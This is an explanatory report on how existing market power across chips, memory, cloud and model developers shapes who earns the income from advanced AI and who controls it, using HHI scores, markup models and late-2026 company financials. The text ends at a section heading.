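# How existing market power shapes who gains from advanced AI, and who controls it

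## Economic rents, market power and the layers of the AI industry

Market power is a firm's ability to charge prices above cost, or offer worse terms than rivals would, without losing business. A few companies already had substantial market power when general-purpose AI models became commercial products in late 2022. Nvidia led in the graphics chips used to train these models. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rented out most of the world's cloud computing, Google dominated web search, and Apple and Google supplied the software on nearly every smartphone.

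AI depends on all of these businesses. Developers train models on the chips, usually in rented data centers, and reach the public through search engines, phones and office software. Economists and competition agencies therefore ask how much of the income from AI will go to these firms, and how much to workers, customers and countries with no leading AI firm. Researchers who study the dangers of AI have a different worry about the same firms, which is that very few organizations will end up controlling the most capable systems. People in both debates use terms from industrial economics.

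### Economic rent and its causes

Economic rent is income above the minimum that would keep a resource or a firm in its present use. Suppose a company makes accelerators, the chips that do most AI computing, and would keep selling them at $10,000 each because that price covers its costs and gives investors an ordinary return. If an accelerator sells for $30,000, then $20,000 of the price is rent. Accounting profit is larger than rent because it also includes the ordinary return that keeps investors from moving their money elsewhere.

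That $20,000 can have several causes, and the cause determines how long it lasts. It is scarcity rent if buyers want more accelerators than factories can make, which pushes the price up until enough buyers drop out. New factories would end it, but slowly. The OECD's 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* lists long development times and supply that responds little to price among the features of the hardware business. Scarcity rent goes to whoever holds the scarce good, so a cloud company that ordered its chips early can collect some of it by renting them out at a high price.

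A seller earns monopoly rent when buyers have no alternative supplier and it chooses to keep its price high. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips (Akimitsu 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence*). If ASML doubled its output, buyers would still have only one supplier. Innovation rent is the reward for a better product, and it lasts until competitors catch up. AI model developers can lose this advantage quickly. The OECD tracked which developers offered the best performance at a given price and found that they stay in that group for only a few months.

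Actual profits usually mix scarcity, monopoly and innovation rents. NVIDIA reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in late October 2026, including $107.6 billion from data centers, and Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) gives its net income as $65.3 billion. Limited manufacturing capacity, a lack of close rivals and a superior product probably all contribute to that income, but the accounts do not separate them. The proportions matter for policy because more factories would shrink the scarcity part and antitrust action might shrink the monopoly part, but confiscating the innovation part would weaken the incentive to design better chips.

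### Markups

A markup is price divided by marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. A markup of 1.2 means a price 20% above that cost. Syverson (2019), in *Macroeconomics and Market Power*, uses the gap between price and marginal cost as the measure of how much market power a firm has. Its size depends on how readily customers leave. Shapiro and Yurukoglu (2024), in *Trends in Competition in the United States*, give the simplest pricing rule for a firm that maximizes profit:

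P = MC × ε / (ε − 1)

Here P is the price, MC the marginal cost, and ε the elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage of sales the firm loses when it raises its price by 1%. The most profitable price is 1.2 times marginal cost if ε is 6, but double marginal cost if ε is 2, because customers are then much less willing to leave.

An AI developer can charge a high markup without earning any rent, because it has to recover a very large training cost from answers that each cost little to generate. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), a modeling study, describes the fee that developers charge per unit of use as a markup over the marginal cost of running the model. It treats that markup as rent, although some or all of it may be needed to pay for training. For example, a hypothetical developer that spends $2 billion on training and charges $3 for a quantity of text that costs $1 to generate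 has a markup of 3, but it must sell a billion such quantities to recover the cost of training. Shapiro and Yurukoglu note that most firms need some gap between price and marginal cost to pay for fixed costs, including research.

The same modeling study argues that the lasting rent comes from the trained model and its brand, because anyone can rent broadly similar accelerators and competition therefore pushes down the return on hardware. As a description of late 2026, this is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's results. Xinhua reports a gross margin of 74.8%, so Nvidia's revenue was nearly four times the direct cost of what it sold. Gross margin is only a rough guide to markup, since it uses average production costs and leaves out research spending. The study may still prove right in the long run if other firms' chips become good substitutes.

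### Why a concentrated market is not always an uncompetitive one

Firms seldom publish their marginal costs, and market shares are easier to find. Competition agencies therefore begin with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, or HHI, which is the sum of the squared market shares in percent. Imagine a market in which five firms hold 35, 25, 20, 15 and 5% of sales:

35² + 25² + 20² + 15² + 5² = 1,225 + 625 + 400 + 225 + 25 = 2,500

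Squaring market shares gives large firms extra weight in the HHI, so the leader, with about a third of the market, accounts for almost half of the index. Dividing 10,000, the score of a pure monopoly, by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, which is four here.

US agencies call a market with an index above 1,800 highly concentrated, so the invented market qualifies. If its two smallest firms merged, the index would rise by twice the product of their shares, or 150 points. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, from the 2023 merger guidelines, a merger that raises the index by more than 100 points in such a market is presumed unlawful, though the companies may rebut the presumption. The 1,800 threshold is a convention that the agencies adopted in 1982, raised to 2,500 in 2010 and restored in 2023. A market that stayed at 2,200 throughout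 would have changed category twice, even if its firms competed in the same way.

Akimitsu calculates that the layers of the AI industry range on this scale from about 1,150 for the use of leading models to the maximum for ASML's machines. In a 2019 symposium paper that Akimitsu summarizes, Berry and co-authors warn against inferring market power from such numbers, a practice that earlier economists relied on and later ones abandoned. They want evidence from each industry separately.

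The problem, Syverson explains, is that concentration is a result of competition, and different kinds of competition push it in opposite directions. In the Cournot model, where firms sell an identical good and each decides how much to produce, the average margin as a fraction of price equals the HHI (on a scale from 0 to 1) divided by the elasticity of market demand. In this model, more concentration does go with more market power, but the HHI alone is not enough to determine how much. The invented market has an HHI of 0.25, so its average margin is 12.5% of price if the demand elasticity is 2, and 50% if it is 0.5.

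Syverson's second model gives the reverse result. Firms have different costs and sell slightly different products. As buyers come to see the products as closer substitutes, they move to the cheaper sellers, high-cost firms close, and the lowest-cost firms take a larger share of sales. Concentration rises, but margins fall and buyers are better off. In Syverson's worked example, an eightfold drop in product differentiation halves the average margin but doubles the average profit of the surviving firms, because they sell so much more. High profits therefore don't prove that competition is weak either. If customers came to see AI models as interchangeable, a few low-cost developers might take most of the sales in the same way.

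Shapiro and Yurukoglu argue that concentration figures can be used to judge power over prices only if they cover products that buyers regard as reasonable substitutes. Nvidia has a modest share of all semiconductors, which include the controllers in washing machines, but a very large share of AI accelerators. Akimitsu replies that each layer of AI supply is a single step for which users have few or no substitutes, so a high concentration score marks a real bottleneck. This addresses where to draw the market's boundary but not why one firm came to dominate a layer, since a supplier can reach 90% of a market either by being better than its rivals or by keeping them out.

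Basu (2019) explains in *Are Price-Cost Markups Rising in the United States?* that much recent research estimates markups directly because concentration is so ambiguous. Markups are also hard to interpret, because they rise both when prices go up and when costs fall and firms pass on only part of the saving. In the second case, customers may be paying less than before.

### From chips to applications

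The AI industry starts with equipment and chips. ASML builds the machines that print circuits onto chips, and TSMC of Taiwan uses them to make the most advanced chips. TSMC also does most of the advanced packaging, which joins processors to memory. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory, and Nvidia designs most of the accelerators, with AMD a distant rival. The next layer is cloud companies, which rent out compute, the processing capacity that trains and runs models. The largest are Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and smaller suppliers include Oracle, CoreWeave and Nebius. Another layer is data. Scale AI and Mercor supply training examples, while Google and Meta draw on what their own users produce. AI developers then train the general-purpose models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in the United States, Mistral in France, and Alibaba and DeepSeek in China.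 Several of them release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The last layer is applications, which include OpenAI's ChatGPT, the assistants that Google and Microsoft build into search and office software, and many specialized products that run on another company's model.

Few large firms stay in one layer. For *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used software to extract business relationships among about 9,700 organizations from more than 13,000 public documents dated November 2022 to October 2026. They prefer "network" to "chain" because the links form loops, as when a company invests in a customer that spends the money on the company's products. Their map is densest around the 36 model providers they started their search from, and it misses private deals.

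Vertical integration means that one firm operates in, or controls, several layers of the same supply chain. Nvidia, for example, has agreed to buy Hugging Face, a site where developers share open-weight models, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of a company filing. Integration can benefit customers. Suppose a service costs nothing to produce, and buyers would take 100 units if it were free and one fewer for each dollar added to the price. If a chip monopolist sells to a separate cloud monopolist, the first will charge $50, the second will add $25, and buyers will take 25 units at $75. A single firm that owned both businesses would charge $50, sell 50 units and earn more than the two separate firms combined.

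The danger of integration is foreclosure, the use of an input or a sales channel to keep rivals from competing. For example, a cloud company could give its own AI developers the newest accelerators and make competing developers wait. It would lose the fees those competitors would have paid, so foreclosure is worthwhile only if the company gains more in the model business than it loses in fees.

How much market power matters depends partly on whether the market is contestable, meaning that new firms can realistically enter and displace the leaders. The model layer has recently looked contestable. By the OECD's count, the number of developers offering the best performance for the price rose from two to eight in three years. But the OECD still expects the risks to competition to grow, because many of the leading firms also own cloud services that models run on and applications that use them.

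### Who earns the money and who controls the capability

Market power in AI raises two questions: which firms, workers, users and countries receive the income gains, and who can run the most capable systems, decide what they may do, and control access to them. If one or a very few organizations control the strongest systems, capability is centralized regardless of how the profits are split.

The companies that profit from AI may not be the ones that control how it is used. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?* (Peterson, 2026) recalls economist David Teece's argument that the inventor of a valuable technology often loses much of the profit to firms that own what is needed to sell it, such as factories or distribution. Anthropic's operating losses in 2025 exceeded $8 billion on revenue of nearly $4.6 billion. By May 2026 its revenue had grown to an annual rate above $47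 billion, and later reports describe better earnings. OpenAI told investors to expect a cash deficit of $278 billion from 2026 to 2030, according to a press report that Peterson cites. Both companies nevertheless decide which requests their models refuse and which customers may use the strongest versions, while Nvidia, which earned $65.3 billion in three months, makes none of those decisions.

Gallium, a metal used in some chips, is a more extreme case. Akimitsu shows that a 1% rise in the price of an input raises the cost of the finished product by 1% multiplied by the input's share of that cost. For gallium the share is negligible, so even a steep price rise would bring its producers little of the income from AI. But China refines about 99% of the world's primary supply, and in 2024 it banned exports to the United States. A government with that much control over supply can hold up production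 by withholding exports, even though it could capture little of the income by raising the price.

Income and control affect each other. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026), a policy commentary, argues that whoever controls access to computing power can determine whose models compete. Nvidia has some influence over who can build a powerful model, because it chooses which customers to supply first in a shortage, but this falls well short of directing the model once it exists. The OECD expects countries without their own AI developers to see real gains in productivity but receive only a limited share of the rents. It adds that they would be exposed to foreign suppliers' prices, selective access and export controls, so a country could grow richer from AI while others decided whether it could keep using it.

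## Chip suppliers and the division of profit along the supply chain

When a customer pays for an AI service, the money passes along a chain of companies. The developer pays a cloud company for computing, the cloud company pays Nvidia for accelerators, and Nvidia pays TSMC for manufacturing and SK Hynix for memory. The service also depends on the electricians who wire the data center, but they don't earn Nvidia's margins because a builder can hire others. A supplier can raise its price until the buyer would rather switch or go without, so profit concentrates in the layer of the chain that is hardest to replace.

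### Two monopolies in a row

The earlier example of a chip monopolist that sells to a cloud monopolist also shows who gets the profit. In that example, production costs nothing and demand is P = 100 − Q, where Q is the number of units sold and P is the highest price at which buyers will take that many. A single firm that owned both layers would earn (100 − Q) × Q. This is largest when Q is 50, so the firm would charge 50 and earn 2,500.

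If the layers are instead separate firms, the chip firm charges the cloud firm w per unit. The cloud firm earns (100 − Q − w) × Q, which is largest when Q = (100 − w)/2. The chip firm can foresee this, so it expects a profit of w × (100 − w)/2, which is largest when w is 50. The cloud firm then buys 25 units and resells them at 75.

The chip firm earns 50 × 25 = 1,250 and the cloud firm earns 25 × 25 = 625. Together they make 1,875, a quarter less than the single owner, while customers pay a 50% higher price per unit and buy half as many. Each firm adds its own markup and ignores the sales that the other loses as a result. Akimitsu credits the economist Joseph Spengler with proving this in 1950. The chip firm earns twice as much as the cloud firm only because it sets its price first and the cloud firm must either accept that price or not buy.

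Suppose next that many competing cloud companies replace the cloud monopolist. They push the final price down to what they pay for chips. The chip firm now charges 50, sells 50 units and makes a profit of 2,500. If chip suppliers compete instead and the cloud company is a monopolist, chips sell at cost, which is zero here, and the cloud company makes the 2,500. Customers pay 50 in both cases. Competition in either layer removes the double markup, but the monopolist in the other layer takes all the profit.

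A chip supplier's profit rises gradually as its customers compete more with one another. For example, when four equal cloud companies each decide how much to sell, customers buy 40 units at a price of 60 each. The chip supplier earns 2,000 and the cloud companies share 400. The supplier therefore has a reason to help new cloud companies get started.

Firms at one layer of the supply chain can also take the profit without a monopoly. If hundreds of small factories made the chips but could together produce only 20 units, competing cloud companies would bid the price up to 80. The factories would earn 1,600 in scarcity rent even though none of them withheld output.

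### Concentration from models to lithography

Akimitsu's HHI scores, which use figures available in July 2026, rise steeply from the models toward the equipment that makes chips.

| Layer | Leading share | HHI | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of leading models | 19%, largest provider | about 1,150 | Usage on one platform, July 2026 |
| Cloud | 63%, top three | 1,410 | Revenue, 2025 |
| Chip-design software | 74%, top three | 2,030 | Industry estimate, 2025 |
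| High-bandwidth memory | about 57%, largest of three | 4,174 | Industry estimate, 2025 |
| Advanced packaging | 90%, TSMC | 8,100 | Industry estimate, 2025 |
| Leading-edge lithography | 100%, ASML | 10,000 | Only one maker |

High-bandwidth memory is the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an accelerator. Accelerators have no score because Akimitsu had only the leader's share, about 86%. Squaring that share gives 7,396, so the true index is at least that high. The other scores are also minimums wherever a source groups small suppliers together, because Akimitsu squares only the shares of suppliers the source names. The packaging score, for example, is 90 squared.

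The figure for models is the weakest. It comes from OpenRouter, a service that software developers use to send requests to many companies' models, so it excludes people using the ChatGPT app. It also measures usage rather than revenue. Chinese open-weight models, many of them very cheap, accounted for about 66% of OpenRouter's activity in July 2026, yet OpenAI and Anthropic together collected about $27 billion in the quarter that began that month. An index based on revenue would probably be much higher than 1,150.

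The cloud score has a different defect. It uses revenue as a stand-in for installed computing capacity, but that revenue includes ordinary business such as hosting websites, so a company could have a small share of the cloud market and a large share of the accelerators. Better data might change the scores for models and cloud substantially, but would hardly change the ranking at the other end of the supply chain, where one company packages nearly all advanced accelerators and another makes all the most advanced lithography machines.

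### Profits in late 2026

Most of the profit goes to the companies that design and make chips. TSMC's gross margin was 66.4% in the third quarter of 2026, according to 张 in *台积电Q3净利润7631亿元新台币超预期*, compared with Nvidia's 74.8%. SK Hynix did better than either. *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (Nam, 2026) reports that its operating margin was 80%. That figure is what remained after research and running costs as well as production costs, so its gross margin must have been higher.

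The two best-known independent developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, lost money. OpenAI's adjusted loss was larger than its revenue (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). Anthropic returned to a small operating loss after a profitable second quarter (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

| Company | Revenue, $bn | Operating profit or loss, $bn | Operating margin | Source |
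|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 115.8 | 77.5 | 67% | NVIDIA |
| SK Hynix | about 79 | 62.8 | 80% | Nam |
| TSMC | 46.7 | about 27 | 59% | 张 |
| Anthropic | 17.0 | −0.6 | −3% | Nolan |
| OpenAI | 10.0 | −10.9 (adjusted) | −109% | Dina |

Nvidia's quarter ended on October 25 and the others' ended on September 30. The two developers' figures are not quite comparable, because Anthropic's revenue includes cloud companies' sales of its models, whereas OpenAI sometimes records only the portion it receives from a partner, as Dina notes. Anthropic's 15% margin is on its own adjusted basis, which excludes stock-based pay and $2 billion of charges for matching employees' donations. TSMC and SK Hynix also earn revenue outside AI, and smartphones brought in 21% of TSMC's. Even so, the three suppliers made about $168 billion in operating profit in the quarter, while the two developers lost about $11 billion.

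The HHI is a poor guide to which suppliers earn the highest margins. Memory has a much lower HHI than packaging, yet SK Hynix's margin is 21 percentage points above TSMC's. Nam reports that SK Hynix's revenue rose 328% in a year and its operating profit rose 632%, which implies a margin of about 47% a year earlier. The same three companies made high-bandwidth memory throughout, so their number cannot explain the rise from 47% to 80%, but a shortage can. According to 董 in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*, SK Hynix's managers told investors that customers wanted more than twice what the company could supply.

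The example of two monopolies suggests that TSMC, which is upstream of Nvidia and does about 90% of advanced packaging, should earn more than Nvidia, but its operating profit is only about a third as large. Part of the reason must be that TSMC bargains with Nvidia over price instead of making a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and each would lose heavily if the other walked away. TSMC may also be holding its prices down to discourage customers from paying for rival factories. According to 张's *台积电法说会*, TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said in October that the company did not intend to leave business to others and had nearly 25 construction projects under way.

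A larger difference is that final customers pay for everything in the example, while much of Nvidia's income clearly comes from investment made ahead of revenue. In one quarter Nvidia sold $107.6 billion of data-center products, about four times what OpenAI and Anthropic received from their customers, although other companies earn money from AI too. Cloud companies fund this investment with income from their older businesses and borrowed money, and developers fund it with their shareholders' money. Late-2026 profits therefore show who receives the investment in AI, but they are weaker evidence of who will receive the income from AI once that income has to cover the spending. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, calculates that Anthropic's annual revenue must grow to hundreds of billions of dollars to recover what it has promised to spend on compute.

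### Price increases and loss of supply

Akimitsu concludes that the threat from a concentrated upstream supplier is the loss of the input, not a higher price. This is convincing for gallium, which makes up a very small share of a chip's cost, and Akimitsu's evidence concerns minerals. But the abstract and some later passages extend the conclusion to upstream inputs in general. It doesn't hold for chips, because they make up a much larger share of their buyers' costs, so a higher price is also a threat.

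Anthropic is a good test because it has published its accounts. Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* that the company's compute costs rose to 58% of revenue in the third quarter. They were about $9.8 billion, or 56% of its $17.5 billion in operating expenses. If compute became 10% more expensive, those expenses would rise by about 5.6%, or $1 billion, compared with an adjusted operating profit of only about $2.5 billion.

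Spending on compute covers buildings, electricity and the cloud company's margin as well as chips. Akimitsu cites an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group, that servers make up 60% of the cost of owning a very large AI data center. On that basis, servers account for up to a third of Anthropic's total costs. That share is thousands of times larger than the share for a metal that makes up a negligible part of a chip, and a supplier that accounts for so much of a customer's costs can do serious damage just by raising its prices.

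Anthropic blamed its third-quarter loss mainly on compute bought under short-term commitments, which it said "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year contracts, according to Nolan. Its adjusted margin fell from 19% to 15%, largely for the same reason. Anthropic plans to replace the short-term purchases with long-term capacity, including its own data centers, which would also let it avoid some of the cloud companies' markup.

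Higher compute prices don't necessarily make AI services more expensive right away. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Less than a third of that, by estimate, went to serving customers, and most of the rest went to research and development. A developer facing higher compute prices can therefore avoid raising its own prices for a while by training less, though it may then fall behind its rivals.

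Akimitsu is right that losing supply would be worse than a price increase. A 10% increase would cost Anthropic $1 billion a quarter, but without compute it would have nothing to sell. Suppliers seldom want to cut off a customer, because they normally earn nothing on a chip they refuse to sell. In a shortage, however, another buyer is waiting to pay the same price, so turning a customer away costs the supplier very little. Scarcity therefore strengthens both the threat to raise prices and the threat to withhold supply.

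### Customers' own chips and Nvidia's software

Nvidia's largest customers are trying to make Nvidia easier to replace. Google designs accelerators called tensor processing units (TPUs), and Amazon has a line called Trainium. Both companies use their own chips and rent them to others. According to Downing, Anthropic's filing lists about $800 billion of contracts for TPUs and for graphics processors of the kind Nvidia sells.

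An alternative can reduce a supplier's profit even if nobody buys it. The chip monopolist in the earlier example sells to competing cloud companies, charges 50 and earns 2,500. If those companies could make an equally good chip for 30, the monopolist would have to charge just under 30. It would still make every sale, but its profit would fall to about 2,100. If they could make the chip for 10, its profit would be about 900. Alternatives could therefore shrink Nvidia's margin without reducing its 86% share of accelerators, so the margin is the better sign of how strong the alternatives are. Nvidia's margin is 74.8%, which shows little pressure so far.

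Software is one reason, because engineers have written programs with CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, since 2007, and code tuned for it needs work before it runs well on other companies' chips. Suppose switching costs a buyer the equivalent of 15 per unit. The monopolist could then charge almost 45 against a rival chip that costs 30, and would earn 2,475, nearly the full monopoly profit. Rewriting code costs less per chip for a company that runs a few models on hundreds of thousands of chips than for a university or small firm, so competition from other companies' chips protects the largest buyers from high prices first. Nvidia's planned purchase of the model-sharing site Hugging Face might add to its advantage if the site came to favor software made for Nvidia's chips.

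According to secwatch.observer, Nvidia sold $60.1 billion to the largest cloud companies in the latest quarter and $47.5 billion to all other data-center customers, whose purchases had grown 195% in a year. The growth rates imply that sales to the largest cloud companies rose about 71%. Those companies have the most advanced in-house chips, so the slower growth may mean they are moving some work off Nvidia's. It could also just reflect a boom among smaller cloud suppliers.

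If the large cloud companies move away from Nvidia, much of the profit may stay with Nvidia's suppliers, such as TSMC and SK Hynix. TSMC manufactures chips for Google as well as for Nvidia and AMD, and Google's TPUs need high-bandwidth memory, as Nvidia's accelerators do. Google and Amazon would keep part of what they now pay Nvidia. But TSMC and SK Hynix would still have few or no competitors, and the cloud companies would be no more able to replace them than Nvidia is.

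### Suppliers that finance their customers

Nvidia also invests in companies that buy its chips. In 2023 it took a stake in CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia accelerators. Cen and colleagues describe circular financing as one possible sign of market concentration and anti-competitive behavior, but add that some loops in the supply network are healthy.

In a hypothetical deal, Nvidia buys $40 million of new shares in a young cloud company, which then buys accelerators for $100 million that cost Nvidia $25 million to supply. Nvidia reports $100 million of revenue and a gross margin of 75%, although $40 million of that revenue was its own money. If the shares hold their value, Nvidia has lost nothing. If they become worthless, Nvidia has in effect given the customer a $40 million discount, selling the accelerators for $60 million at a margin of 58%.

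Funding small cloud companies may still be good business for Nvidia. In the example of two monopolies, the chip firm earned 1,250 when it sold to one cloud company, 2,000 when it sold to four and 2,500 when it sold to many. Small cloud companies that have no chips of their own keep Nvidia from depending on Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and they compete with those three for tenants. Nvidia's sales outside the largest cloud companies grew 195%, but it is unclear how much of that growth depends on Nvidia's own money. These smaller customers are also more fragile than the largest cloud companies. CoreWeave's shares and bonds both fell sharply in mid-October, 张 reports, as investors worried about whether AI spending would pay off.

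Other suppliers have begun to take on similar risks. Broadcom, which helps Google produce TPUs, is providing a financial backstop for a $63 billion chip deal involving Anthropic, according to Dina. A supplier that guarantees its customers' bills can sell more in good years, but in a slump it would lose money on the guarantees as well as orders.

### Memory contracts and export controls

Memory booms used to end in a price collapse because high prices led all the manufacturers to build factories, which opened at about the same time. Hsiao (2026), in *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted*, describes a shift, at least for now, to long contracts and limited supply. SK Hynix has signed agreements, usually for five years, with 14 large customers, including the main cloud companies. The agreements cover more than half its capacity for 2027 and 2028. They set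 a price range and require deposits, 董 reports, so the company gives up some of the gain from a worse shortage in return for protection against a slump.

SK Hynix expects the shortage to last through 2030 and says its main memory products are effectively sold out until 2029. This is a seller's forecast, and the company is about to spend much more on factories, which could ease the shortage. Its managers say new factories add less supply than they used to because advanced memory takes more steps to make. If they are right, memory makers will keep taking income from the companies that buy from them. Some customers are already ordering memory stacks of 8 layers instead of 12 to spread the limited supply across more accelerators. Developers and cloud companies without a contract must compete for whatever the 14 customers with contracts have not reserved.

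Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall to between 71% and 72% in the quarter that ends in January, on revenue of about $130 billion. That is roughly $4 billion less gross profit than it would earn at a margin of 74.8%. Possible causes include expensive memory and the cost of starting production of its new Vera Rubin systems. Nvidia has also raised its commitments to suppliers from $279 billion to $390 billion. These secure scarce parts, but Nvidia would still have to pay for them if demand dropped.

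Under export controls, Nvidia's forecast includes no revenue from data-center processors in China, but the company still expects record sales. The controls cost it little while chips are in short supply, because it can sell elsewhere those it may not sell to Chinese customers. They would cost it much more after the shortage ended. Chinese organizations released 79 of the 164 leading models that Akimitsu counts for 2025, and American ones released 68, though the count gives a minor model the same weight as the best. A government can accept lost sales that a company would avoid, so Washington or Beijing is a more realistic threat to supply than Nvidia is. But the controls also leave China's chip designers with a large home market and no competition from Nvidia's best products. If they use income from that market to build good accelerators and sell them abroad, Nvidia's customers elsewhere will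 have another alternative, and Nvidia will find it harder to hold its prices.

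## Cloud companies as suppliers, investors and rivals of AI developers

Most AI developers rent their accelerators from cloud companies instead of buying them. A cloud company may also own shares in a developer and sell models that compete with the developer's. Google, for example, rents its TPUs to Anthropic, has invested billions of dollars in it, and offers Gemini models to Anthropic's business customers. When Anthropic grows, Google collects more rent and its stake in Anthropic gains value, but Gemini may lose sales. How Google treats Anthropic depends on which effect is largest and on how easily Anthropic could move to another cloud.

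### Cloud market shares

Businesses spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, 55% more than a year earlier. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) lists suppliers' market shares, as estimated by the market-research firm Synergy Research Group, and the growth that the larger companies reported.

| Company | Share, Q3 2025 | Share, Q3 2026 | Growth in reported cloud revenue |
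|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | 29% | 26% | 39% |
| Microsoft Azure | 20% | 19% | 48% |
| Google Cloud | 13% | 16% | 103% |
| Alibaba | 4% | 4% | 45% |
| Oracle | 3% | 4% | 62% |
| SpaceX/xAI | not listed | 3% | not given |
| Anthropic | not listed | 2% | not given |
| CoreWeave | not listed | 2% | not given |

The top three together hold 61%. Summing the squares of the listed shares gives an HHI of about 1,340, a little below Akimitsu's figure for 2025 and well under the 1,800 threshold for high concentration.

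Other sources give much higher figures. The OECD puts the top three companies' share of the global cloud market at 74% in 2023, citing Gambacorta and Shreeti, two economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). Their own summary, *Unpacking the AI supply chain*, also describes the figure as a share of the global market. But *Big techs' AI empire*, a World Commerce Review column based on their work, applies it only to infrastructure-as-a-service, the rental of basic servers and storage. For cloud computing as a whole, Lehmacher's *Where Does Your AI Actually Run?* quotes BIS shares of 31% for Amazon, 24% for Microsoft and 11% for Google, a total of 66%.

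Synergy measures a wider market than basic servers. According to Digitalisation World's *Cloud market keeps growing at over 40%*, it also counts ready-made platforms, such as managed databases, and private clouds that a supplier hosts for a single customer. Most of the gap between 74% and 61% therefore comes from this difference in definition and is not evidence that the leaders have lost market share. Even figures from the same research firm may not be comparable. For the second quarter of 2026, Haranas reports a combined share of 67%, also from Synergy. The three companies can hardly have lost six points in three months while growing this fast, so the 67% probably covers a narrower market.

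Shares within individual countries can be higher. Koo and Hogg (2025) collected the findings of national competition authorities in *Competition in the Provision of Cloud Computing Services*, a background paper for the OECD. According to these findings, Amazon and Microsoft together had 80% of the Dutch market in 2020 and 74% of the Korean market in 2021.

Critics of regulation respond that the leaders' positions are not secure. Truth on the Market's *OECD Cloud-Computing Competition Study Offers Solutions in Search of a Problem* points out that Amazon's share fell from 45% in 2019 to 39% in 2021. The latest figures show Amazon losing another three points in a year, but Google gained three. The combined share of the top three fell only from 62% to 61%, and those three companies received roughly three-fifths of the year's additional spending.

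### Why customers seldom leave

The largest cloud companies have lower costs because of their scale. They get volume discounts on processors and can spread the cost of writing software over many more users. A new entrant must also build data centers and networks before it has customers, and Koo and Hogg note that it could not recover most of what it spent on them if it failed.

Fees for moving data make it expensive to leave a cloud company. Customers can put data into a cloud for free but must pay to take it out, and competition authorities have found fees that exceed the supplier's cost by as much as 8,000%. Suppliers charge by the amount of data moved, although their own costs depend on the maximum capacity of their connections. If the fee were 5 cents per gigabyte, a business with 10 million gigabytes would pay $500,000 to move them. Since 2024 the three largest companies have waived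 these fees for customers who leave altogether, but a business that uses two clouds may still have to pay to move data between them.

Discounts for committed spending can deter switching more than the fees do. Suppose a business buys $10 million of cloud services a year at list prices and gets 10% off everything as long as it keeps buying that much, so it pays $9 million. A rival offers to take over work that costs $2 million at list prices. If the business accepts, it loses the discount on the remaining $8 million, so moving saves money only if the rival charges less than $1 million, half the list price. A rival that could take over everything would need to offer only slightly more than 10% off, but few smaller suppliers have the range of services to do that. These contracts usually run for one to three years.

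Software licenses work in a similar way. Many businesses depend on Microsoft's Windows Server and its database software, and Microsoft's terms can make this software more expensive to run on Amazon's or Google's cloud than on Azure. Amazon and Google then have to charge less for their servers to offer the same total price.

Inertia also helps keep customers with their cloud company. Each cloud has its own commands for storing data or starting a server, so a customer that moves has to rewrite code and retrain staff. Cloud companies also recruit customers early. In Britain, promising start-ups could get free credits worth up to $150,000 from Microsoft, or $100,000 a year for two years from Google. IBM, a much smaller cloud supplier, offered at most $18,000.

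Most of this affects a large AI developer less than an ordinary business, because the developer spends billions of dollars on compute, so a $500,000 fee hardly matters, and it can negotiate its own terms. But the developer's customers are ordinary businesses. A bank that keeps its records on AWS, for example, will find it easiest to use models that AWS sells, especially if the purchase counts toward the bank's spending commitment. The cloud company then sells the developer's models as well as supplying its compute, and can charge the developer for both.

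### How a partnership works

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two US antitrust agencies, used its power to demand company documents in a study of three partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. The cloud companies, which also developed their own AI models, had invested more than $20 billion in the partnerships, according to the FTC. The FTC's staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), disclosed contract terms that had not been public.

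Tech Monitor reports that in the deals the FTC studied, cloud companies invested in AI developers, which had to spend a large part of the money with their investor. In a hypothetical deal, a cloud company pays $10 billion for new shares in a developer, and the developer agrees in return to spend $30 billion on the cloud company's servers over five years. If supplying the servers costs $20 billion, the cloud company makes $10 billion on the contract and recovers its investment even if the shares become worthless. But if the developer fails early, the cloud company loses both the investment and the remaining orders.

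The investor may also receive a share of the developer's revenue, which affects prices differently from a share of its profit. Suppose a developer spends $1 to answer a batch of questions and gives the cloud company 20% of its revenue. The developer keeps 80 cents of each dollar, so it has to charge $1.25 to break even. If the cloud company instead owned 20% of the developer's shares, the developer would break even at $1, and the owners would divide any profit above that. A revenue share therefore tends to raise prices, like the second markup in the example of two monopolies.

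The FTC describes other terms that give the investor a say in the developer's business, including rights to consultation, control and exclusivity. Exclusivity can bar the developer from renting servers elsewhere, or bar other clouds from selling its models. The investor may also get to use the models in its own products, and it can learn a good deal about the technology and finances of a developer it competes with.

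FTC staff warned in a report that deals between cloud companies and AI developers could limit other developers' access to compute and skilled engineers, make it harder to switch cloud providers, and expose sensitive information. The staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025), a review by the law firm Troutman, calls the report's significance uncertain because the agency prepared it under the Biden administration. The terms of these deals have also changed a great deal since the report, mostly in the developers' favor.

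### Microsoft, Amazon and Google as partners

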